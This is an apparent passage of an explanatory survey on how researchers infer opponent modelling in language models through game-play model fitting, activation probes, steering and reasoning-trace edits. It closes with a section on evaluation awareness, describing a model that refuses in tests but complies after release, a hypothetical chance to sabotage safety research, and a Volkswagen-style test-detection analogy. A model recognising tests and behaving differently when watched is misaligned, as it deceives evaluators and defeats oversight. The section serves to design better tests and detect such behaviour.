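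Extending the argument to beliefs would require goals that depend on what the other player believes, such as leading them to expect heads within five rounds and then showing tails. An agent that could do this for many expectations, against players who learn at different speeds, would need some record of how its moves change what each player expects. The 2025 proof does not cover that case. Winning a single game reliably is a much narrower competence, and Libratus beat four professionals without any model of what they believed.

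## Inferring a player's reasoning from its recorded choices

The tests in the last section need an experimenter who can change what a player knows, but often only a record of the player's moves exists. Psychologists and economists use *cognitive model fitting* on such records. They write down several accounts of how the player might choose, each precise enough to give every possible next move a probability, and find out which one predicts the record best. Researchers have recently used this method to argue that some language models reason about their opponents more deeply than people do. That seems hard to reconcile with the hide-and-seek experiments by Xie and colleagues, in which even GPT-5.4 was poor at reporting what its opponent believed.

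### Fitting rival accounts

In the *inspection game*, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. In the version that *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* describes, the employee earns 50 points if he works when the employer inspects or shirks when she doesn't. Otherwise he earns nothing and the employer scores. An employee who decides by tossing a coin earns an average of 25 points a round, whatever the employer does.

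*The social brain* contrasts three ways to play such a game:

- With *reward learning*, the employee repeats whatever has paid well for him and ignores the employer's choices.
- With fictitious play, he estimates from her past choices how likely she is to inspect, and makes the best response.
- With *influence learning*, he also allows for the effect of his own moves on her. If he has just worked, she will expect more work and be less likely to inspect, so shirking becomes more attractive.

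These correspond roughly to reasoning levels 0, 1 and 2. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, put fictitious play and influence learning into one equation. If p is the employee's estimate of the chance that the employer won't inspect, then after each round

new p = p + η(x − p) + κ(w − e)

Here x is 1 if she did not inspect and 0 if she did, w is 1 if he worked and 0 if he shirked, and e is his estimate of how likely she thought he was to work. The settings η and κ control how strongly he reacts to her move and to his own, respectively. When κ is zero, the equation describes fictitious play.

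Suppose he starts at p = 0.5. With this game's payoffs, e is then 0.2. The table compares fictitious play with η = 0.14 and influence learning with η = 0.3 and κ = 0.1:

| Last round | p under fictitious play | p under influence learning | Better next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| He worked, she inspected | 0.43 | 0.43 | Work |
| He shirked, she inspected | 0.43 | 0.33 | Work |
| He worked, she did not inspect | 0.57 | 0.73 | Shirk |
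| He shirked, she did not inspect | 0.57 | 0.63 | Shirk |

Both accounts favour the same move in every row. So does reward learning if he starts with no preference, because he repeats a choice that was rewarded and drops one that wasn't. In the first row, fictitious play and influence learning also give identical probabilities, so a record containing only such rounds could not distinguish between them.

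The other rows can separate fictitious play from influence learning, because real players don't always make the move they favour. Suppose that, in the second row, fictitious play gives "work" a 60% chance and influence learning gives it 74%. If influence learning is correct, the choices in 100 such rounds would typically be about 75 times as probable under it as under fictitious play.

To fit an account of a player's reasoning, a researcher finds the settings that make the recorded moves most probable. She then scores each account on moves she left out of the fitting, because adding settings can always improve the match to the fitted moves, even if the extra settings capture only chance. Finally, she simulates games with the best-scoring account and checks that the simulated behavior resembles the player's, because the best of the candidates may still be bad.

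### Programs evolved to predict players

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve to write accounts of players' reasoning as programs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and keeps the most successful. The first program chose rock, paper or scissors at random. AlphaEvolve scored later programs, which had at most ten adjustable settings, on how well they predicted a player's moves and how simple their code was. For each type of player, the researchers selected the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

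The human data came from 411 people who had played against 15 of Brockbank and Vul's bots. Eight of these bots counted the player's habits, and seven followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games of 300 rounds against every bot, with the full history in the prompt.

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people. Against the fixed bots, this was largely because the models found the pattern sooner, and people eventually won about as often. GPT OSS 120B won less often as its games went on, possibly because it had trouble using a long history. Against the two hardest habit-counting bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than the one time in three expected from random play, while the other models won slightly more often than that.

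AlphaEvolve searched for programs using half of the games. To test the programs, Wang and colleagues divided the remaining games in two, fitted each program's settings to one part and used it to predict the other. The programs beat a standard model from behavioural game theory for every type of player, and did at least as well as a neural network. The program selected for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's actual moves a typical probability of 49%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

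All the selected programs keep a record of the opponent's moves, but its size differs:

| Player | Frequencies in the opponent table | What the frequencies depend on |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | Nothing |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | Nothing |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 9 | The opponent's last move |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | The opponent's last two moves |

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors bot almost always plays paper after rock, scissors after paper and rock after scissors. A table of three frequencies, one for each move, doesn't help predict the bot's next move because each appears about a third of the time. A table of nine, one for each move after each previous move, shows that paper usually follows rock, so after rock the player should choose scissors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models win more often because their opponent tables are larger.

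However, people also won far more than a third of their rounds against such simple bots. A table of three frequencies can't explain this, so their program must exploit the pattern in some other way. Like every program except the one for GPT OSS 120B, it has a second table, with 27 values that record how well each of its own moves has done in different situations. From this table it can learn that scissors tends to win in the round after the opponent plays rock, without predicting that the opponent will play paper. The size of the opponent table therefore understates what people can exploit.

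The difference between 9 and 27 frequencies may not mean much either. When the researchers refitted the Gemini programs to GPT-5.1's moves, those programs predicted the moves almost as well as GPT-5.1's own program did. The difference between people and language models is better established, because predictions were worse when the program for people was used on the models' moves or the models' programs on people's moves.

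Even that comparison may make people look simpler than they are. Wang and colleagues fitted one set of settings to everyone, since most people had played only one game. Binz and colleagues did the same with the specialised models that Centaur beat. Sharing settings is reasonable for 300 games by the same language model, but the program for people then describes an average player who may not resemble any of them. Wang and colleagues expect expert players to show more sophisticated opponent modelling.

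None of the programs allows for the possibility that the opponent is also modelling the player, so the researchers place all of them at level 1. This does not rule out deeper reasoning, because a further step of "she thinks that I think" makes a program longer, and the selection keeps it only if it improves the predictions enough. The seven fixed bots don't model the player, so against them the extra step has no opponent reasoning to capture.

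Wang and colleagues call the programs "mechanistic hypotheses" and do not claim that the programs reveal how the players decide. They checked that the programs reproduced the players' win rates, but each program received the real history before every move, so its errors could not build up as they would if it played a whole game by itself.

### People and language models in the inspection game

Sohail and colleagues started with accounts from earlier research. They tested 251 people and 2,099 language-model agents in two games. Each agent was a single run of a model, and the study covers only four models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Runs of the same model barely differed, so the large number of agents is better evidence of how consistent each model is than of how language models behave in general.

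In the inspection game, each participant played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that used influence learning. The language models' prompts included the last ten rounds. In some runs, the models also had to predict the employer's choice before making their own, except for GPT-5, which already reasons before it answers.

| Player | Points a round, ordinary prompt | Best-fitting account | Points a round, asked to predict | Best-fitting account |
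|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | A fixed rate of working | 22.4 | Influence learning |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Reward learning | 25.1 | Fictitious play |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Reward learning | 27.8 | Influence learning |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Influence learning | Not tested | – |
| People | 27.3 | Influence learning | Not tested | – |

The fits for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 with the ordinary prompt show why the simulation step is needed. Reward learning fit both models' choices best. But when the researchers simulated it with the settings fitted to DeepSeek, the simulated employee worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek had worked in only 1.4%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 59% and 5%. This is probably because a simulated employee who tries working will often meet an inspection, earn 50 points and learn to work more. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 hardly ever tried working, so their choices contain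 little that could distinguish one account from another.

Influence learning reproduced how often people worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. Sohail and colleagues conclude that it explains human play well, but it predicted people's choices barely better than a model in which each person works at a fixed rate and learns nothing. By their scores, influence learning gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54%, about a third of a percentage point more than the fixed-rate model did. The difference was larger for GPT-5, about 57% against 53%, although the influence-learning simulation switched less often than GPT-5 did.

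Influence learning may also appear to explain choices that come from a simple habit. After working, an influence learner leans towards shirking, and so does someone who just likes to alternate. None of the accounts the researchers compared in this game includes such a habit. When asked to predict, GPT-4.1 switched in 70% of rounds. If it had chosen at random with the same overall rate of working, it would have switched in about 50%. It may have had good reasons for the extra switches, but the researchers should have included an account of a player who likes to alternate.

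### Higher payoffs from poor predictions

All three models tested both with and without a request for a prediction earned higher payoffs when asked to predict. Sohail and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning about what the opponent will do. Yet only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice more accurately than chance. DeepSeek's accuracy was at chance, and Gemini's was significantly below it.

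In this game, an employee who always makes the best response to his prediction wins exactly when the prediction is right, so his share of winning rounds should equal his accuracy. The payoffs are consistent with this, corresponding to wins in 56% of rounds for GPT-4.1, 50% for DeepSeek and 45% for Gemini.

DeepSeek and Gemini must have gained in some other way, most likely by becoming harder to exploit. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked almost every time, so the employer could learn to inspect. Choosing by coin toss would have raised DeepSeek's payoff from 18.0 to 25 points, which accounts for nearly all of its improvement. Gemini gained 8.2 points but still did worse than it would have by tossing a coin. For GPT-4.1, random play would explain 6.5 of the 9.3 points gained, and the other 2.8 may reflect successful prediction. Becoming harder to exploit also explains most of the improvement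 from training Qwen2.5 in the hide-and-seek experiments.

Gemini scored below the 50% expected of a forecaster with no information, so its errors must have followed a pattern. Its moves depended on its predictions, and the employer was learning to anticipate those moves. The employer's program may have predicted Gemini better than Gemini predicted it.

The change in the best-fitting accounts is also less surprising because the prompt told the models to predict the opponent and then choose, which is almost a description of fictitious play. DeepSeek's choices then resembled fictitious play, which shows that it followed the instruction, but not that it would reason this way without being told to. In the study, only GPT-5's choices fitted influence learning without that instruction.

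Asking for a prediction does not always help. In rock-paper-scissors, it left DeepSeek's overall payoff unchanged, though DeepSeek lost less to the more sophisticated opponents. Xie and colleagues asked models to state the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. Against the 2-ToM agent, GPT-5.4 gained about nine points a match as hider but did not clearly gain as seeker. Qwen2.5-32B had been exploiting the win-stay, lose-shift program, but its score fell by 27 points a match as seeker and 32 as hider. Its two sets of prompts also differed in other ways.

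### GPT-5's reasoning depth

Sohail and colleagues set up 40-round games of rock-paper-scissors against opponents programmed to reason at level 0, 1 or 2. Each person played all three opponents in turn, but each run of a language model faced only one, so the researchers combined three runs to make a complete participant. They replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z because language models tend to favour particular moves under their usual names.

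GPT-5 earned the most against every opponent, and earned more the deeper the opponent reasoned. People did slightly worse against deeper opponents, and DeepSeek did much worse.

The researchers estimated the players' own reasoning levels with a model called CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment). In this model, a player starts unsure of the opponent's level, updates the probability of each level after every move, and chooses the best response. A player does best by reasoning one level above the opponent. By this measure, GPT-5 favoured that level against all three opponents. People and DeepSeek clearly did so only against level 0, had partial success against level 1 and failed against level 2.

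This is the strongest evidence in the study that a language model adjusts to how its opponent thinks, but it depends on CHASE's account of GPT-5's reasoning. CHASE calculates the probabilities from GPT-5's moves, and GPT-5 never stated them. The researchers also counted only rounds in which CHASE assigned one level a probability above 50%, which excluded 45% of rounds. There are four candidate levels but only three moves, so at least two levels must favour the same move in every round, and a single move often fits more than one level.

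The estimated levels were also poor predictors of who won. GPT-5 did not earn significantly more in runs where it chose the right level more often, and neither did people who chose it more often. GPT-5's runs may have been too similar to show a link, but people varied more, so a good measure of successful reasoning should be more clearly related to their success.

A simpler process could also make GPT-5 appear to change its depth of reasoning. GPT-5 could have used recent results to choose how far to shift a forecast around the circle of rock, paper and scissors, as Iocaine Powder does. If it usually plays rock, for example, a level 1 opponent will play paper, and GPT-5 might learn that scissors tends to win. A level 2 player would also choose scissors, because she expects the opponent to play paper. The candidates included reward learning and two hybrids of reward learning and fictitious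 play, which fitted GPT-5 less well, but none of them chooses between shifts in this way.

### Do the three studies conflict?

| | Wang and colleagues | Sohail and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Rock-paper-scissors, 300 rounds | Inspection game, 150 rounds; rock-paper-scissors, 40 rounds | Hide-and-seek, 50 rounds in live play |
| History in the prompt | All rounds | Last ten rounds | All rounds |
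| Newest OpenAI model | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
| Evidence about reasoning | Fit of evolved programs | Fit of accounts from earlier research | Error of the model's own forecasts and belief reports |
| Finding for that model | Level 1, with a larger opponent table than people's | Level adjusted to the opponent | Belief reports worse than a constant guess |

Wang and colleagues place GPT-5.1 at level 1, while Sohail and colleagues place its predecessor as high as level 3. The models are closely related, so a real loss of ability between them is unlikely. The methods differ more than the models do. AlphaEvolve had to find one program for play against all 15 bots, and it could discard extra levels of reasoning to keep that program simple. CHASE has the levels built in, and the researchers looked at each opponent separately, so a change of level was more likely to show up. Both results could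 correctly describe the choices they cover.

The hide-and-seek study scored the probabilities that GPT-5.4 stated, while the other two studies scored how well an account predicted the model's moves. This difference could explain why the hide-and-seek study appears to contradict the other two, since moves can be good even when the forecasts behind them are poor, as in matching pennies. In a related point about Sohail and colleagues' work, Xie and colleagues argue that fitting an account to a model's choices doesn't necessarily identify the computation the model used.

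The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to infer from good play. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the progress they see in opponent modelling extends to theory of mind in general. Their data don't test this, because the best programs they found contain only tables of past moves and rewards. Sohail and colleagues' data come closer to testing it, but only if no account based on habits fits GPT-5 equally well. The hide-and-seek results don't settle the question, because a model could use information about its opponent that it can't express as an accurate probability.

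A direct comparison would apply all three methods to one model. The opponents in Sohail and colleagues' games were programs, so researchers can calculate the true probability of each opponent's move. They could have GPT-5 play those opponents, fit the rival accounts to its choices, and ask it in a separate session to forecast the opponents' moves in the same rounds. If its forecasts were close to the true probabilities and changed with the opponent's level, the case for CHASE would be much stronger. If the forecasts were no better than a constant guess while CHASE still fitted GPT-5's moves, GPT-5 might not have the beliefs that CHASE attributes to it.

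## Looking for a model of the other player inside the system

Researchers can't tell from GPT-5's moves or its stated forecasts what it computes before choosing. Those with access to a model's internals can look there for a representation of the other player. They usually use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

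### How a probe works

Suppose a language model plays matching pennies as Even against a program whose expectations are on record, such as a 0-ToM agent. Before each round, a tester saves the model's activations and labels them with the coin the program expected. The probe learns a weight for each activation:

P(program expects heads) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant. w·x is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. With two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and b = 0, the sum is 0.7 and the probability is 67%. Without changing the language model, the tester adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels, then scores the probe on new games.

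*Steering* changes the activations along a chosen direction, often the probe's own weights:

new x = x + αw

With α = 2, the activations become 3 and −0.4, and the probe reads 80%. An opponent playing Odd who expects heads will show tails, so if the model uses this information, it should become more likely to show tails. *Ablation* instead removes the information by deleting the part of the activations along the direction.

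Researchers use probes to support three claims, which need different controls:

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the opponent | Score random directions in the activations, and train a similar classifier on the prompt alone. The probe should beat both. |
| The model uses the information | Steer or ablate it. The model's choices should change as predicted, and a random direction of the same size should have less effect. |
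| The information concerns the opponent | Test the probe where the opponent's expectation and its usual cue come apart. |

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes presence from use. A successful probe shows that information is present, and an intervention can show that behaviour depends on it, but neither shows what the information is about. In ordinary games, the program's expectation follows the model's recent coins, so a probe that only detects a run of heads would score well. The tester can rule this out by hiding some coins from the program. If the probe still reads "expects heads" after five heads that the program never saw, it is detecting the coins rather than the program's expectation.

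### A chess player's skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model to predict the next character in the text records of 16 million Lichess games. The model never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

Karvonen then trained a probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050, and it was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on an untrained network with random weights, whose activations still contained the moves in scrambled form. Only the 21-point difference is evidence of something the model learned to compute.

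To test whether the model used this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak ones. He added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model played the weakest level of Stockfish. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the model's score in 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win:

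| Start of the game | No steering | Towards high skill | Towards low skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop to 11.9% is weaker evidence than the rise from 16.7% to 43.2%, because almost any disturbance could make a chess program play worse, and Karvonen reports no comparison with a random direction. Damage is a poor explanation for the rise. These results are the best from several settings, but the gain is too large to be explained by selecting the best setting.

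The probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill, although no weak player had made the opening moves. This indicates that the model's estimate depended on the quality of the moves, which was the only evidence it had. The model then seems to have continued these games with weak moves, even though it could play much better.

A system that continues a text in the same style will play worse when its opponent plays badly. A person who thinks her opponent is weak has no reason to play worse herself, and might set a trap that a stronger player would avoid. Karvonen's steering changed the moves the model wrote for its own side, so it doesn't show that the model kept a separate estimate of its opponent. A tester could look for one in games between a strong player and a weak one. If the model keeps separate estimates, probes should recover both players' ratings, and steering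 one player's rating should mainly change the forecasts of that player's moves.

When the model forecasts a person's moves, its estimate of their skill counts as an opponent model in the broad sense. The model infers skill as a trait, like the bluffing types in poker, and needs no account of what the player believes.

#### Playing badly without losing the knowledge

Newer work supports Karvonen's suggestion that a model can keep abilities it isn't showing. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, which receives the player's rating as an input. Finding the rating in its activations would therefore not prove that the model infers it. The same is true of its successor, Maia-3. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 receives the rating as a point on a line between two learned vectors, one for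 weak play and one for strong.

Jiao and colleagues instead tested what information about the board Maia-2 still represents when it imitates a beginner. They collected over a million positions in which it predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They trained probes to detect 172 facts about a position, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes' average accuracy stayed close to 96% at every rating, so the model still represented threats that it predicted the beginner would ignore.

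At ratings below 1200, Maia-2 chose the best move in 14.4% of these positions. Strengthening the internal features linked to the relevant fact raised this to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it to 16.3%. Retraining just the final layer, which turns the activations into moves, raised it to 82.8%. Jiao and colleagues note that these interventions show what can be recovered from the activations, not where Maia-2 normally adjusts its play to the rating.

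However, the 172 facts describe the board rather than the player. Maia-2 could predict a beginner's mistake by giving threats less weight at low ratings, without representing that the beginner has overlooked a specific threat. To look for such a representation, a researcher would need labels for what each player had noticed, perhaps from recordings of where they looked.

### A character's beliefs

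Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, could label what a character believed because they used stories. In one, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained probes to read from the language model's activations whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

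They probed the *attention heads* of Mistral-7B, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but were more than 80% accurate on a group in the middle layers.

The researchers then steered the model along the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false", and asked what the character believed. They did the same with a DeepSeek model of similar size:

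| Model | Right when the character saw the change | Right when she missed it | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Both models did much better on false beliefs, but the last column suggests different reasons. A model that ignores what the character saw will usually give the same answer to both versions of a story and get exactly one right. Steering cut the share of stories with exactly one right answer from 66% to 35% for Mistral, but raised it from 46% to 61% for DeepSeek. Mistral became more sensitive to what the character had seen, while DeepSeek mostly became more likely to give the outdated answer, whether or not she had seen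 the change. DeepSeek did improve somewhat on a related task about what the character would do next, where the share of stories it got right in both versions rose from 31% to 39%.

To read Noor's belief, a probe has to combine the kind of milk in the statement with whether she saw the swap. A simple classifier that adds up separate clues from the words can't do this, so the model must have already combined the two, at least partly. But it may have used a rule about seeing, which would give the wrong answer if a friend told Noor about the swap. A stricter test would train the probe only on stories about seeing and then apply it, unchanged, to stories where the character learns of the change some other way.

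Later research has repeated the basic finding and shown some of its limits. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied similar probes to models that process both images and text, and also found that simple classifiers could separate beliefs held from different perspectives. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' representations of beliefs improve with model size and with training to follow instructions. It also reports that representations of other people's beliefs shift with changes in prompt wording that shouldn't matter, while representations of the true state of the world are fairly stable.

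The direction a probe finds may therefore depend heavily on the researcher's wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this for probes that detect whether a model is being tested. Directions built from differently worded prompts had an average similarity of 0.37 (1 means identical), compared with 0.9995 when the wording was the same and the test items differed.

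### Opponents in games

Probes have had mixed results in games where a model has to infer hidden facts from play. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested open models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. In the simplest games, each player had two actions, and the opponent chose between its two with fixed probabilities. Probes estimated those probabilities more accurately than the models did when asked. Across all the games, probes were more accurate than the models' own statements on four of five hidden facts.

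A language model may therefore have information about its opponent that its belief reports don't accurately reflect. This makes GPT-5.4's poor belief reports in the hide-and-seek experiments weaker evidence that it lacks a model of its opponent, but nobody outside OpenAI can check its activations for one.

The probes' results need to be compared with those of the input-only control, a simple predictor that received only the information in the prompt. The control estimated the opponent's probabilities nearly as well as the probe did, because the answer is close to a count of past moves, but it stayed near chance at identifying which of two types the opponent belonged to. On that second task, probes on the larger models exceeded 75% accuracy when the types differed only in how often they chose each action. Their accuracy fell below 65% when each type had one strategy for blue rounds and another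 for red rounds. The models seem to infer more than a count, but not reliably.

Sobotka and colleagues also steered the models towards different estimates of the opponent's strategy. In about 70% of trials (against 50% expected by chance), a model's play moved closer to how it plays against an opponent who really uses the estimated strategy. In poker, steering OpenAI's model towards an estimate that the opponent held a stronger card worked no better than chance.

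In about 95% of the two-action games, the models would have earned more by playing the best response to the probe's estimate, partly because they favoured whichever action was labelled A. These losses show that the models fail to use evidence in their prompts. They don't prove that a model holds a good private estimate and ignores it, because a count of past moves is nearly as accurate as the probe. Stronger models have less of this problem. GPT-5.4 mini mostly acted on its stated estimates in games with two actions, but the gap between its estimates and its actions returned in games with three.

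These probes all test for the opponent's strategy, type or cards, but not for what the opponent expects the model to do. A researcher could test for that with the k-ToM agents by training a probe on their recorded expectations, comparing it with a formula based on recent moves, and then steering the model to see whether its choice of coin changes.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might write "she has lost twice with heads, so she will switch to tails" and then show tails. The model may have chosen tails before writing that sentence, or for another reason, so the sentence does not prove opponent modelling.

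Researchers often measure how *faithful* written reasoning is by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint should appear in its reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and others in which reasoning models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they used in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites *Lie to Me* (2026), where faithfulness in 12 open models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's training than on its size. These figures give little reason to trust written reasoning by default, but they don't measure how often a model bases its move on its stated prediction about an opponent.

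A weaker check is whether the move fits the prediction. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games for this check in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, where different reasoning levels lead to different moves. In one game, players choose a number up to 20, and the right choices for levels 0 to 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A single number therefore identifies which of the ten levels a player used, which a choice between heads and tails can't do.

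Four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually chose the best response to the belief they had written down. They were much less accurate when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves than when they read a description of it. Zhang and Sarkar say that they measured only whether the models' choices were consistent with their written beliefs. A model that picks a number first and then writes a belief to justify it would be just as consistent.

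#### Editing the reasoning

A researcher has to change the text to test whether a written prediction affects the move. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two questions: whether the model needs its reasoning, which a researcher can test by cutting the reasoning short or deleting steps, and whether the model follows its reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong, which a researcher can test by inserting an error.

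Suppose a model playing Even writes "she will show heads" in 100 rounds and shows heads each time. The tester changes "heads" to "tails" and lets the model continue. If it now shows tails in 80 rounds, compared with 10 after a change to an irrelevant sentence, the written prediction affects its move. When the model plays Odd, the same edit should switch its move from tails to heads. If the move doesn't change, the tester has to read the rest of the model's reasoning, because the model may have noticed the error and corrected it.

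Like supplying a true or scrambled belief in the prompt, this shows only that the model can use a prediction. The prediction may still come from counting past moves.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes how a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect. Each opponent followed one of five fixed rules. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked the model which rule the opponent was using and what its own next move would be, and recorded the probability of each answer.

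The model's view of the opponent usually settled before its choice did. Against an opponent who always defected, its view settled 29% of the way through the reasoning, and against one who copied the model's last move, 88%. The choice settled at about 98%. Deleting a single sentence from the reasoning sometimes changed what the model was likely to write later.

We would expect this order if the model chooses its move by first identifying its opponent, but the order doesn't prove that it does. Asking about the opponent may cause the model to produce a guess it would not otherwise have made. The deletion tests also measured changes in the later text rather than in the final move.

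More reasoning did not always help. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up wrong about the copying opponent, it had reached the right answer earlier and then abandoned it. Some of these mistakes were reasonable, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and a copier facing constant defection looks exactly like a player who always defects.

The model also played well without identifying its opponent's rule. Against an opponent that chose at random, it identified the rule only 26% of the time but gave the best move an average probability of 87%. Defecting is the best reply to a random player, and the model already tended to defect when it was uncertain.

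## When a system seems to anticipate its safety test

In a safety test, an evaluator tries to find out how a model will behave in ordinary use, but the model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Suppose it refuses every dangerous request in the test but grants some of the same requests after release. It may have recognised the test from the test's appearance, or it may have inferred what the evaluator wanted to see. Both are forms of *evaluation awareness*, in which a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use in its activations, words or behaviour.

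### Recognising a test without modelling the tester

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from model year 2009 to 2015 with software that could detect an official emissions test. In such a test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road, it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

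The car's software needed only a rule that linked a few measurements to a setting. The engineers knew about the examiner and what she hoped to find out, but the software represented neither. A steering wheel that stays straight while the wheels turn at changing speeds is a good sign of a test, regardless of who is running it or why. Researchers at West Virginia University first measured the difference by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, which removed the laboratory's cues.

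A language model could acquire a similar rule during training without anyone intending it. An evaluator could then make her test look like ordinary use, as the researchers in West Virginia did.

Making a test realistic works less well against a model that infers the evaluator's purpose. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will sabotage research, so she gives it an unguarded chance to do so. She can copy the wording, file names and interruptions of real work, but she can't remove the chance, because the test would then measure nothing. A model that considers why anyone would leave a safety project unguarded could identify the test from that chance alone.

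She can find out which kind of model she has by keeping the cues of a test the same while changing what the evaluator seems to want. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of borderline chemistry questions in ordinary use. In the test, a document in its working folder indicates that the evaluator is looking for dangerous answers in some runs and for needless refusals in others.

| System | Ordinary use | Test for dangerous answers | Test for needless refusals |
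|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores tests | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Recognises tests and becomes cautious | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Infers what the evaluator wants to see | 60% | 30% | 90% |

The document must not tell the model how to answer, or a change in its answers would show only that it follows instructions. As a control, the evaluator can use a document about how some other system is scored, which should not change the model's answers. She should also try aims that published tests have not used, because the model could have learned a separate rule for each familiar kind of test.

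### A probe that mistook layout for testing

Much of the evidence that models recognise tests comes from probes. Researchers train a probe to separate benchmark questions from real conversations, and take high accuracy as a sign that the model represents the difference between a test and ordinary use. But benchmark questions also look different from conversations, since many have a fixed layout with lettered answers. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by collecting prompts of all four kinds:

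| | From a test | From ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three standard benchmarks | Real users' requests, which a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from a benchmark of dialogues | Real users' requests |

She trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and real requests of similar length, using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. She trained a second, paired probe on all four kinds, so that the format no longer revealed the answer. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests:

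| Prompts | Usual probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from the dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise a layout. When Devbunova rewrote real requests in an academic tone but kept their layout, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests.

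The paired probe may have learned to recognise where the prompts came from, so the fall from 94.5% to 7.2% does not establish that it had found the model's representation of a test. Every ordinary prompt, in either format, began as a request in a single collection, and every casual test prompt came from a single benchmark. Devbunova trained the probe on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the other 20%, so none of the test prompts came from a new source. The perfect score on dialogue lines also suggests this problem, because an opening line of dialogue may contain no request, and it is hard to see how a model could detect a test from that line alone. The probe could have recognised the style of those lines even if the model did not represent them as part of a test.

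Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from two sets of harmful requests that researchers use for safety testing. Neither probe labelled any of them as a test. Llama may not represent such requests as tests, in which case the probes could be reading the model correctly. But the result does not support the idea that the paired probe detects tests in general. A better check would be to train the paired probe on some benchmarks and conversation logs and try it on others.

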